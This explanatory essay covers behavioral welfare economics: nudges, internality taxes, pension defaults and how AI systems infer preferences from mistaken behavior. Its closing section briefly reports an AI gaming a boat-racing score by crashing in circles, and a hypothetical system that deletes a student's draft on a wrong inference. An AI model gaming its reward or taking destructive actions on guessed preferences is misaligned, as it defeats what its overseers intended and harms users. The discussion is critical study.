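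At other times, they mean that people admit they are failing to do what they think best. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts to the kitchen because his dinner guests were filling up on them, and the guests thanked him. Sugden accepts that they wanted this nudge, but he thinks such cases are less common than behavioral economists suppose. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and knows the dietary advice, why she usually chooses cake. She might say that she can't resist it. But she might also say that her friends eat just as much sugar, that her fat grandparents lived to a great age, or that the experts will soon change their minds. These may be poor reasons, but if Jane believes them, she isn't acting against her own judgment.

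Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied with a series of invented cases, four of which appear below.

| Person | Before the nudge | Nudge | After the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | Wants to take his heart medicine but forgets | Text messages from his doctor | Takes it and is glad |
| Ted | Wishes he could quit smoking | Graphic pictures on cigarette packs | Quits and is glad |
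| Jonathan | Likes talking on the phone while driving | Vivid warnings | Stops and is glad |
| Mary | Has no preference between health plans | Automatic enrollment in a cheap or a generous plan | Prefers whichever plan she has |

Luke and Ted want the result both before and after the nudge, so it doesn't matter which judgment a planner uses. The choice matters for Jonathan, who liked making calls and changed his mind only because of the warnings. Sunstein suggests that a direct inquiry into Jonathan's welfare might settle which judgment to use.

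Mary's case is harder because she would approve of either plan once she had it. Sunstein replies that her judgment still limits what a planner can do, since a plan she ended up disliking would fail the test. He thinks a planner choosing between the plans she would accept must either consider her welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

In his reply, Sugden denies that people's judgments necessarily settle down after a nudge. He uses another of Sunstein's cases, in which Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasizes what he could lose without it. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. A planner who promises to follow Thomas's later judgment then has to choose between the one he made with the doctor and the one he made after reading the website.

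Sunstein says the ultimate goal is welfare, and people's own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. This resembles Hausman's view that preferences are evidence of welfare. The position is reasonable, but it allows a planner with better evidence to overrule people's own judgments. Sugden points out that this invites the charge that Thaler and Sunstein think they know what is best for everyone, which Thaler has firmly denied.

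Sunstein and Sugden both accept nudges for people who admit to a self-control problem, so they argue about how many such people there are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question covered any issue, however small, in any part of life. The question also began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge towards saying yes.

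Sugden prefers to look at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" lets gamblers lock their own accounts for a fixed time. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, which would be nearly 6% of users in a year if nobody used the button twice. This figure is hard to interpret too, because many gamblers have no problem and some who do may not bring themselves to press the button. Neither figure measures how many people want help with everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch.

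### Control over one's own choices

Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch raised a different objection in 2010, arguing that people can lose some control over their own evaluations and decisions even when they keep all their options. A planner who relies on people's inertia or inattention takes away some of that control, even if the result is good for them, while one who gives them reasons does not. On this view, there is little wrong with reminding Luke to take his medicine, but a default that works because people don't get around to changing it is more worrying.

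Sunstein and Thaler argued that the right to opt out respects autonomy adequately, and that it would be "fanatical" to let autonomy override everything else in such cases. But a customer who doesn't notice that the display is steering her has no reason to resist it. Their better reply is that something will influence her anyway. She has no more control over her lunch if the cake comes first by accident than if the fruit comes first by design. The design does give the director power over her, but this is less troubling if the director openly explains the arrangement and customers can object to it.

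Sunstein compares nudging to a GPS device. He considers the device paternalistic about means but not ends, because it is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, while the driver still picks the destination. Sugden replies that if this is paternalism, then so is hiring a mechanic or buying a road atlas, and the word loses any useful meaning. The comparison also leaves out that the driver decides whether to use the device, whereas cafeteria customers didn't ask the director to guide their choices.

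### What planners can know

Even a planner who wants to follow people's own judgment may not be able to discover it. Whitman and Rizzo (2021), in *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, argue that whether a choice was a mistake depends on why the person made it, but that economists look for inconsistency because it is easier to observe than people's reasons. Someone may also leave their preferences inconsistent because working out a consistent ranking isn't worth the effort.

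Whitman and Rizzo also object to how planners resolve conflicts within a person. If Norma plans to eat salad and then orders pizza, a planner usually favors the salad plan. Whitman and Rizzo call this a non sequitur, because the conflict does not show which preference is mistaken, and they suspect that planners pick the more socially approved one. Some argue that people eat too much sugar because their ancestors evolved when it was scarce. Whitman and Rizzo similarly reply that this may explain why people love sugar, but the preference is still real, and sugar is cheaper now. They would prefer economists to offer their findings as friendly advice to equals.

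Sunstein replies that nudges often change the choices of uninformed or biased people but not those of informed, unbiased people. A planner can then use the second group's choices as a guide. This is reasonable when the two groups want similar things, but Goldin and Reck's pension data give some reason to think their preferences can differ.

Sunstein later called an approach of this kind "Hayekian," after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners lack the knowledge scattered among individuals. Sugden (2021), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, objects that Hayek and Sunstein address fundamentally different problems. Hayek was concerned with what individuals know and the planner doesn't, whereas Sunstein is mostly concerned with what individuals get wrong.

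Sunstein and Thaler suggest some rules of thumb for planners who can't measure welfare, one of which is to pick the default that the fewest people reject. They imagine that 10% of drivers opt out when the law presumes that they will donate their organs, and 30% opt in when it doesn't. Presuming donation is then the better default, because 10% of drivers reject it, compared with 30% for the alternative. Organ donation mainly benefits other people, but a planner could apply the same rule to a pension.

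On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 30% of drivers donate under either default, 10% refuse under either, and the other 60% accept whichever default they get. This rule therefore follows the majority of the drivers who choose consistently. A planner learns nothing about what the other 60% want by counting them as satisfied.

### How far the steering goes

Critics also worry that mild interventions will lead to stronger ones. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes behavioral economists' policy proposals as ranging "from mild to downright intrusive." Sunstein and Thaler reply that some influence is unavoidable and that the right to opt out limits how far a planner can go. They add that anyone who expects officials to lose control in this way admits that self-control problems exist.

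The right to opt out is an important protection, but Sunstein and Thaler do not treat it as absolute. In 2003, they allowed planners to override the presumption in favor of free choice when a choice is demonstrably bad for the person making it. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, a newsletter post, Sunstein writes that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, but that nudgers might support mandates and bans if the evidence is very strong. He has also defended minimum fuel-economy standards for cars, partly on the grounds that buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs. The argument for nudging can therefore become an argument for compulsion, but this does not show that adopting a nudge makes a later ban more likely, since a government could decide that the nudge had worked well enough.

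Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge that planners also make mistakes and face pressure from interest groups. They again rely on the right to opt out, this time as a safeguard against bad plans. It works well when people know what they want. Few customers, for example, would keep asparagus-flavored ice cream just because it was the default. But when people are less sure, most keep the default, even if it is a bad one. The safeguard is therefore weakest for unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing investments, where Sunstein and Thaler think people most need help.

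### Choosing for other people

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how people use this kind of power. Some of their subjects acted as "choice architects," who decided which options another person, the "chooser," could pick from. The options were sets of payments on different dates, so a chooser could be more or less patient. Choice architects had opportunities to give advice, but they often removed the impatient options instead, because they believed this helped the choosers.

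They did so even when all the payments were delayed. This is hard to justify as a correction for present bias, because present bias has no effect on Dan's choice when both payments are in the future.

In an earlier version of the study, *Projective Paternalism* (2019), the researchers compared three possible motives:

- A behavioral welfarist acts as a correctly informed planner would.
- A mistakes-projective paternalist removes options that she wishes she could reject when choosing for herself.
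- An ideals-projective paternalist tries to bring other people's choices into line with her own aspirations.

People who restrict others' choices may be projecting their own mistakes, like a dieter who hides the cake from her guests because she can't resist it herself. They may also be projecting their ideals, like a marathon runner who hides the cake because he thinks everyone should aspire to eat as he does. Ambuehl and colleagues found that projecting ideals best explained what choice architects did in the laboratory, and that these choices predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

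This result is a problem for the claim to serve people's own judgment, because the choice architects sincerely thought they were helping. A planner can have good intentions and still substitute her own ideals for other people's. Officials with better data and more public scrutiny might do better than experimental subjects. But officials also answer to voters, who may support paternalistic policies for the same reason the subjects did.

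### Opportunity instead of welfare

As an alternative, Sugden proposes in his reply to critics of *The Community of Advantage* that economists advise citizens, rather than a planner, about arrangements that benefit all of them. He recommends that citizens judge these arrangements by the opportunities they provide, and he defends markets as a way for people to cooperate for mutual benefit.

He compares this to advising a 30-year-old about pensions. Other things being equal, she will want the larger pension, and neither she nor her adviser has to decide now whether she will spend it on a cruise, nursing care or stray dogs. Similarly, Joe benefits from being able to buy either cake or fruit, even if the display affects which he takes, and nobody has to discover which he really prefers.

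A person's opportunities in a market also depend on what other people are willing to trade. For a whole economy, Sugden therefore considers every group of people and every exchange they could make among themselves with the goods they own. His criterion requires that, for each exchange, either the market allows it or somebody in the group can already get something clearly better. He shows that an economy meets this criterion whenever it is in competitive equilibrium, meaning that people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell at the going prices.

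One of Bernheim's objections is that behavioral welfare economists could also address their advice to citizens. Sugden partly agrees, but says that citizens must first accept that they make the mistake in question. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might want a regulator to make the most important terms prominent. According to Sugden, Sunstein's argument for fuel-economy standards can be addressed to car buyers in this way only if they agree that they neglect fuel costs.

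Bernheim also expects Sugden's criterion to leave many questions unanswered, as P* does. Sugden replies that P* has gaps when a person's choices conflict, whereas his criterion doesn't depend on what people actually choose. But he accepts a related complaint that the criterion can't rank two economies that both fail it, because an economy either meets it or doesn't. He proposes that opportunity increases when the set of exchanges open to groups of people grows, including exchanges they could improve on.

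Suppose a loaf costs two fish in one town and four in another, and the towns can't trade. Once they can, the price settles at three fish in both. People can now make exchanges that they couldn't make before, so opportunity has increased by Sugden's measure. But someone in the first town with 12 fish can now buy only four loaves instead of six. Sugden accepts that markets can't protect everyone from such losses. His extension also can't rank two policies if each allows exchanges that the other rules out, so Bernheim's complaint is still partly justified.

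This approach gives the cafeteria director little guidance. Customers can buy the same food however she arranges it, so their opportunities give her no reason to put the fruit first. But if they ask her to do it because they can't resist the cake, she has a reason that Sugden would accept.

Some people might want fewer opportunities. Sugden considers a resident of a small town who wishes he could stay away from a new hypermarket but can't resist its low prices. He concedes that he says little about such people in his book, and that he may have been too casual in doubting how common they are. Something like the betting firm's panic button would suit this resident, because it would let him restrict himself without restricting his neighbors.

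## Taxes, pension defaults and other policies built on corrected preferences

Governments tax, subsidize and ban some products partly because officials think people buy too much or too little of them by mistake. To set such a policy, an official needs to know what people would choose without the mistake and how much the mistake harms them. Economists call this harm, which people overlook when choosing, an internality, whereas an externality is harm to others, such as the harm from second-hand smoke.

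The internality from a sugary drink is only the harm to health that the drinker fails to take into account. As Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) point out in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, someone may know the risks and rationally decide that the enjoyment outweighs them. If she instead thinks the risks are half as large as they are, the internality is the half she leaves out.

### The tax that offsets an average mistake

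Suppose a soda costs $2 to make and sell, and Tess ignores the $1 of harm each one does to her health. She keeps buying until another soda seems worth less than $2 to her, when it is really worth less than $1. A $1 tax raises the price to $3, so she stops when another soda is really worth less than $2, as she would have at the original price if she had counted the harm. The government can return the revenue to consumers, so the tax payments need not leave them worse off overall.

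A tax also affects people who make no mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky derive the best single tax in a simple model where the government returns the revenue and a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Raising the tax t slightly changes total welfare by

W′(t) = (t − γ̄) × D′(t)

Here D′(t) is the change in the quantity people buy, which is negative, and γ̄ is the average mistake in dollars per unit, with more weight on groups whose purchases respond more strongly to the tax. Raising the tax helps as long as t is below γ̄, so the best tax is t* = γ̄.

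In a population split into two equal groups, one group makes a mistake of $1 per soda and the other makes none. If each group buys 100 fewer sodas for every dollar of tax, the best tax is (100 × $1 + 100 × $0) / 200 = $0.50. If the mistaken group buys only 50 fewer, the best tax is (50 × $1 + 100 × $0) / 150, or about $0.33.

The response matters because a tax corrects a mistake only by changing what someone buys. Giving up one more soda produces a net gain of 1 − t if the buyer was mistaken and a net loss of t if not. Here 50 mistaken purchases disappear for every 100 unmistaken ones, so gains and losses balance when 50(1 − t) = 100t, which again gives a tax of about $0.33.

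Even the best tax is a compromise between the two groups. When both respond equally, the $0.50 tax produces a total gain of $25. Free information that completely removed the mistake would produce a gain of $50 without affecting the other group.

### Light bulbs and the informed buyer

The US Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 set efficiency standards that ruled out traditional incandescent light bulbs. According to an official analysis, the lighting standards would save consumers a net $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) observe that either something had stopped consumers from making these savings on their own, or the analysis had left out some disadvantage of the new bulbs.

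The Australian government relied more openly on corrected preferences when it banned inefficient bulbs. Its 2008 impact statement argued that incandescent bulbs sold well because they look cheap to anyone who ignores running costs, and that many people lack the skills to compare lifetime costs. It added that for other people the savings are too small to justify the effort. These people may not be making a mistake, so their purchases are a poor reason for a ban.

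Allcott and Taubinsky measured the mistake in an experiment with 1,533 US consumers. Most first made 15 choices between a compact fluorescent bulb (CFL) and a pack of four incandescents, at different prices. The treatment group then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with CFLs, including electricity. The control group read about other things, such as trends in bulb sales. Everyone then made 15 choices. The researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out with real bulbs and money, so people had a reason to choose carefully.

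The information raised the amount people would pay for the CFL, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of informed consumers chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

To turn this result into a policy, the researchers treated informed choices as the standard and measured people's mistakes by how much the information changed what they would pay. They assumed that the information was a "pure nudge," meaning that it fully informed people and drew their attention to energy costs but had no other effect. They then calculated the effects of increasing a subsidy for CFLs. The table shows some of the steps.

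| Increase in subsidy | Share of purchases that switch | How much more buyers valued incandescents | Average mistake | Welfare effect per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $0 to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | +$0.20 |
| From $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.03 |
| From $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$0.05 |
| From $10 to a ban | 4.3% | $15.00 | $1.77 | −$0.57 |

In the first row, buyers thought the incandescents were worth $0.50 more than the CFL, but they undervalued the CFL by $2.11. Each therefore gains $1.61 by switching, and 12.6% of $1.61 is $0.20. A $3 subsidy is the best of those the researchers compared, with a total gain of $0.26 per package. A ban produces a total loss of $0.44.

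The ban does badly because of the 4.3% of purchases in the last row. These buyers would rather pay $10 for incandescents than take the CFL for free. Based on answers to a hypothetical question, the researchers assumed that these buyers valued the incandescents at $15 more than the CFL. If the true figure were $10, the lowest value consistent with their choices, and the other numbers were unchanged, the ban would still lose about $0.22 per package. But it would improve welfare if everyone's mistakes were at least 1.69 times as large as estimated.

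Allcott and Taubinsky consider the pure-nudge assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. People might have chosen CFLs to please the researchers, for example. To check this, the researchers also told some participants that CFLs contain mercury and warm up slowly, and the results were similar. Some mistakes also probably remained after the lesson, since the effect was 34% larger among the informed consumers who could later state the savings correctly.

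A second experiment, in a chain of home improvement stores, found that information had no statistically significant effect on the share of shoppers buying CFLs. This could mean that shoppers' mistakes were smaller, which would strengthen the case against a ban, or that busy shoppers took in less of the information. Both experiments date from a market with very few LEDs, so they are poor evidence about a ban today. The calculation also leaves out pollution, which could justify a ban even if buyers made no mistakes.

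### Sugary drinks, knowledge and self-control

By mid-2019, seven US cities and 39 countries taxed sugary drinks. The most common rate in the US cities was 1 cent per ounce, or 12 cents for an ordinary can. A short lesson might correct people's beliefs about sugar but would do little for their self-control, so Allcott and colleagues needed a different standard from the one used in the light-bulb study.

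The researchers compared consumers with other people who seemed not to make mistakes. According to Bernheim and Taubinsky, they measured knowledge with a nutrition questionnaire and asked respondents and their spouses whether the respondents drank more sugary drinks than they should. They used well-informed people who did not report drinking too much as the standard for everyone else. Because these people might like soda less, the researchers also asked how much respondents liked various drinks and how much they cared about health.

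Economists have also compared experts with other shoppers when buying medicines. Pharmacists and doctors correctly named the active ingredient in headache remedies 90% of the time, against 59% for the general population, and were less likely to pay extra for a brand name. Because they are experts, it is fairly safe to conclude that other buyers were missing relevant information.

The next step is to express overconsumption in money. In an illustration from Bernheim and Taubinsky, mistakes increase someone's purchases by 30%, and each 1% cut in price would increase purchases by 1.5%. The mistakes therefore have the same effect as a 20% price cut, which is 1 cent per ounce if the drink costs 5 cents per ounce.

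This method is more convincing for nutrition knowledge than for self-control, where it assumes that the right choice is the one a person would commit to in advance. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about this assumption. Someone who says she drinks more soda than she "should" may only mean more than her doctor would like. Her spouse may agree without knowing whether she thinks the pleasure is worth it. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that some economists may favor long-run plans out of "type-A paternalism," in which successful workaholics impose their own values on others.

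An official might be able to justify a tax of about 1 cent per ounce without settling this dispute. Two studies estimate that sugary drinks cost the US health system roughly 1 cent per ounce, and insurance passes most of this on to other people. Allcott and colleagues estimate the resulting externality at 0.8 to 0.9 cents. They caution that this may be too high, partly because some evidence suggests that obese workers with employer insurance pay for their health care through lower wages. Internalities matter more for justifying a higher tax, and the researchers calculate that the best nationwide rate may be above 1 cent.

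Poorer people pay more of a tax on sugary drinks because they drink more of them. Americans with household incomes below $25,000 get about 200 calories a day from sugary drinks, compared with 117 for those above $75,000. But poorer people may also gain more from cutting back. Suppose a woman overvalues sugary drinks by 3 cents per ounce, and a tax of 1 cent per ounce leads her to drink 800 ounces a year instead of 1,000. She pays $8 in tax and gains $5 from drinking less. Whether she ends up better off depends on how the government spends the $8. If she barely changed how much she drank, she would pay nearly $10 and gain almost nothing.

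### Why employees stay with the default

Automatic enrollment greatly increases participation in pension plans. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea in which participation among new US employees rose from 49% to 86% under automatic enrollment. Choukhmane writes in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* that such policies affect about 100 million people, and that New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Turkey apply them to all private-sector workers.

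Participation is a poor measure of long-run saving. An employee who is enrolled automatically and contributes 3% of her pay saves 30% of a year's pay over ten years. If she would otherwise have joined three years later and contributed 6%, she would have saved 42%. In that case, automatic enrollment made her join earlier but save less. For a colleague who would never have joined, the whole contribution is additional saving, unless he saves less elsewhere or borrows more.

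Even a real increase in saving can leave someone worse off, for example if he has expensive credit card debt. To judge a default, an economist needs to know why people stick with it. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) consider four possible causes, which have different implications:

- If changing the contribution is a real nuisance, staying put may be sensible, and a good default spares people the trouble.
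- If employees keep putting off the paperwork, the nuisance may be small, and a deadline might help them more than a different default.
- If they have not noticed the default, their contribution shows nothing about what they want.
- If the default serves as an anchor, changing their idea of a reasonable contribution, they may sincerely favor different rates under different defaults.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Seventy would be best off contributing 6% and thirty contributing nothing. Being at the wrong rate costs an employee $200 a year. All of them behave as if changing the rate would cost $500, so nobody changes it. The firm can set the default at 6%, set it at zero, or make everyone choose. The table shows the total loss to employees in the first year.

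| Policy | If changing or choosing really costs $500 | If it really costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 6% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Default of zero | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Everyone must choose | $50,000 | $2,000 |

The employees behave identically in both columns until the firm makes them choose. Making them choose is the worst policy if the trouble is real and the best if they are exaggerating it. How much trouble it really is matters less when people can keep the default.

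Bernheim and colleagues conclude that almost any default contribution could be best under some combination of theory and welfare standard. They find reasonably robust arguments for two defaults, the highest contribution that the employer will match and zero, and they describe the kinds of evidence that would settle which one applies.

Employees may also make several mistakes at once. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine people who overestimate the benefits of compound interest but are also too impatient, and who save too little overall. Teaching them about interest would correct one mistake but make them save even less. An economist can evaluate the lesson by assuming that another policy will fix the impatience, for example by letting people commit to saving. The economist can then study one mistake at a time, but the lesson may do harm if nobody introduces the other policy.

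### When a nudge changes behavior without helping

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that the average change in behavior can be a poor guide to a nudge's effect on welfare, which also depends on whether the nudge increases or reduces the variation in people's mistakes. Yet officials often call a nudge successful if many people do what it encourages.

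Suppose Lena overvalues a can of soda by $1, while Paul values it correctly. A health label lowers each person's valuation of a can by $1, and each buys one fewer can for every dollar their valuation falls. Under these assumptions, misvaluing a can by m dollars costs a person m²/2 dollars.

| | Lena's mistake | Paul's mistake | Change in cans bought | Total loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
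| No label | $1 too high | None | None | $0.50 |
| Label affects only Lena | None | None | One fewer | $0 |
| Label affects only Paul | $1 too high | $1 too low | One fewer | $1.00 |

The second label puts Paul off a drink he would have enjoyed and does nothing for Lena. This could easily happen if the people who read labels are those who already worry about their health. An official who looks only at sales would think the two labels equally successful.

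Allcott and colleagues tested real labels in two experiments, one on the fuel economy of cars and one on the health effects of sugary drinks. The labels reduced purchases of inefficient cars and sugary drinks, but may have lowered welfare because they changed how much mistakes varied between people. The researchers also identify two cases where a nudge's average effect does not matter. In one, the government always sets the best tax, which already offsets the average mistake and leaves only the differences between people. In the other, price changes fully offset the change in demand. If supply is fixed, for example, a label lowers the price until people buy as much as before, so it can only change who buys the product.

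A nudge can also burden people who respond in the intended way. Home energy reports compare a household's electricity use with its neighbors'. A family may use less after receiving one, but it may also spend time looking for savings, put up with a colder house or feel ashamed. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) used a field experiment to account for such burdens and found that the reports still increased welfare, though by less than traditional evaluations suggest. A working-paper version estimated that those evaluations overstate the gain by a factor of 3.7, so an apparent gain of $37 would be worth $10. It also estimated that sending the reports only to suitable households would double the gain.

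Economists can measure these costs by finding out what people would pay to receive or avoid a nudge. That amount includes annoyance and effort that an electricity bill does not show, but it may also reflect social pressure. Bernheim and Taubinsky raise this problem about charity collectors. If people feel obliged to hear collectors out, the same sense of obligation may affect what they would pay to avoid them. Someone might likewise agree to receive energy reports because refusing would look irresponsible.

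A nudge may also do more harm as it becomes stronger. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) examines participation in WIC, a US food program for low-income mothers and young children. Under one of its two measures of welfare, strengthening a participation nudge beyond 5 percentage points lowered welfare, because the losses to additional participants outweighed the benefits of keeping others in the program.

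Firms may respond to nudges too. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models a monopolist selling to customers who underestimate their own future temptation. More effective defaults and reminders can make these customers better off, but they can also lead the firm to adjust its contracts in ways that increase exploitation.

### Comparing nudges with taxes

There is a long-running dispute about whether nudges have much effect, especially when governments use them on a large scale. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) argue that judging an effect small requires comparing it with an alternative. They collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes. The average electricity nudge reduced consumption by only 4.75%, but it would take a tax of about 11% to achieve the same reduction. Studies of electricity, cigarettes and flu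 vaccines showed signs of publication bias, so the published results probably overstate the effects, but the researchers report that correcting for this does not change how the policies rank.

They also estimated the welfare gain from each nudge and from the best tax, or the best subsidy for vaccines, assuming no existing taxes or subsidies.

| Market | Price change with the same effect as the average nudge | Yearly gain from the nudge | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy |
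|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 11% | $104 per household | $744 per household |
| Water | 17% | $23 per household | $26 per household |
| Cigarettes | 28% | $104 per smoker | $69 per smoker |
| Alcohol | 34% | $196 per drinker | $278 per drinker |
| Flu vaccine | 104% | $28 per person | $61 per person |

Nudges produced more welfare for each dollar the government spent, but price changes produced a larger total gain in every market except cigarettes. List and colleagues conclude that nudges are useful additions to taxes and subsidies but rarely replace them. The gains in the table include benefits to other people, such as less pollution from power stations, as well as the value of correcting people's mistakes.

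The main estimates also assume that a nudge removes a mistake completely and does nothing else. The mistake is then as large as the price change that would have the same effect. The average cigarette nudge works like a tax of about $2.25 per pack, so under this assumption smokers overvalue a pack by that amount. If a frightening picture makes smokers overestimate the danger, the calculation still treats the picture's whole effect as correcting a mistake.

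The light-bulb study gives another reason for caution. For buyers who were almost indifferent between the bulbs, the estimated mistake was $0.94 using a similar calculation from sales and prices, but $2.11 using the change in what each person would pay after the lesson.

List and colleagues repeated their analysis using results from the label experiments, which suggest that nudges remove only about 44% of the mistake for energy and water and 17% for the health-related products. The ranking changed only for cigarettes, where the tax now did better than the nudge. But the estimated mistakes became much larger. If a nudge worth $2.25 removes only 17% of the mistake, smokers are overvaluing each pack by about $13.

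Under the original assumption, the best US cigarette tax is $3.00 per pack, close to the actual average of $3.01, and a further nudge would reduce welfare by discouraging smoking too much. If the mistake is really $13 per pack, the same formula implies that the current tax is far too low.

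## How AI systems infer preferences from mistaken behavior

Economists' estimate of how much smokers overvalue cigarettes depended heavily on what they assumed about nudges. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system to do what people want. They usually infer what people want from their behavior, so the result depends on what the developers assume about people's mistakes.

Writing down an AI system's goal directly can also go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention one that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It never finished the course, because it found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

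In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions earn the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes somebody's actions and looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain them. Developers of language models use a related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a "reward model" on these comparisons to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

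Both methods resemble Samuelson's revealed preference. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

### Treating mistakes as noise

Developers know that people don't always choose what they like best. They usually allow for this with the formula

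P(a) ∝ e^(βu(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, u(a) is its value to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, choices are random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. With only two options, the formula becomes

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

This method works well when mistakes are random. Suppose two websites sell the same theater seat. Site A charges $6, while site B charges $5 and adds a $2 fee on the last page. Let each dollar be worth one unit of value and let β be 1. If customers notice the fee but sometimes click the wrong button, about 73% will buy from site A. A system that observes this can correctly infer that buying from A is worth $1 more.

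Now suppose that most customers overlook the fee, and 80% buy from site B. The system will infer that B is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or $1.39, more than A, when it is worth $1 less. Observing another million customers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Assuming that customers choose less reliably would make the error larger, since a β of 0.5 doubles B's inferred advantage to $2.77. A shopping assistant trained on these choices would recommend site B, which leaves customers $1 worse off.

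Correcting for the wrong mistake can be just as bad. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. The student's mistake was underestimating the work, but a system that assumes it was impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

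### Why behavior fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a system could avoid such errors by inferring a person's goals and mistakes together. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A pair of p and R fits if applying p to R produces the person's actual behavior. They assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

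Consider Jack, who sought medical help to stop smoking but still lights up. The table gives five explanations of his behavior.

| What Jack wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Good health | Sensibly, except when a craving defeats him |
| Bad health | He pursues the opposite of what he wants, with the same lapses |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly rationally |
| To do anything except what he does | Perfectly perversely |
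| Nothing at all | By fixed habits that ignore his wants |

All five predict that he will go to the clinic and that he will smoke. Any goal fits his behavior if the planner ignores that goal.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and argue that this doesn't solve the problem:

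1. Any explanation that fits can generate Jack's behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. "He wants to do exactly what he does" adds only a short instruction to a program for his behavior. The same is true of the last two explanations in the table, so all three are about as simple as possible.
3. The sensible explanation needs more information, such as how strongly cravings affect each of his choices.
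4. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so wanting bad health is about as simple an explanation as wanting good health.

The third step is the least certain. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgments of irrationality are detailed and vary from person to person. People asked about the Allais gambles, for example, disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The other steps are mathematical, though they require a programming language that can express simple operations briefly. Even if the third step is wrong, the fourth means that a system can't use simplicity to determine whether Jack wants to be healthy or ill.

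Knowing how a person reaches decisions might help to infer their preferences. In another of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has a better hand. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But the parts of a human brain have no labels, and even reading code works only if its labels mean what they seem to mean.

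People judge each other's goals all the time, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system needs such assumptions too, and it can't infer them from behavior alone.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Shah and colleagues consider three assumptions that could narrow down the explanations. Each resembles one that economists make.

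| Assumption about the person | Similar assumption in economics |
|---|---|
| They plan in the same way in similar tasks | The same degree of loss aversion affects a patient's answers to several survey questions |
| Their behavior is close to rational | People mostly choose what benefits them |
| The observer already knows what they want in some tasks | Customers want the cheaper of two tariffs for identical electricity |

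Assuming that people plan consistently isn't enough, because Jack could be consistently perverse. We could instead assume that he is nearly rational, which rules out perversity but also favors the explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does. This assumption can mislead us about the ticket buyers, because their choices look most rational if they like site B.

Knowing what people want in some tasks is more helpful. If a system knows that ticket buyers want to pay less, it can learn that they overlook fees added late in the purchase and correct for this when they book hotels. But Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Economists had the same problem when the parameters for correcting patients' answers varied between health states.

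Economists would call this a problem of identification. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that predict the same observations. He writes that economists treat this as their defining challenge, while reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally worked with simulators they control and worried more about computing time. Dan's choices between $100 and $120 posed the same problem, because either too little concern for the future or too much could explain them.

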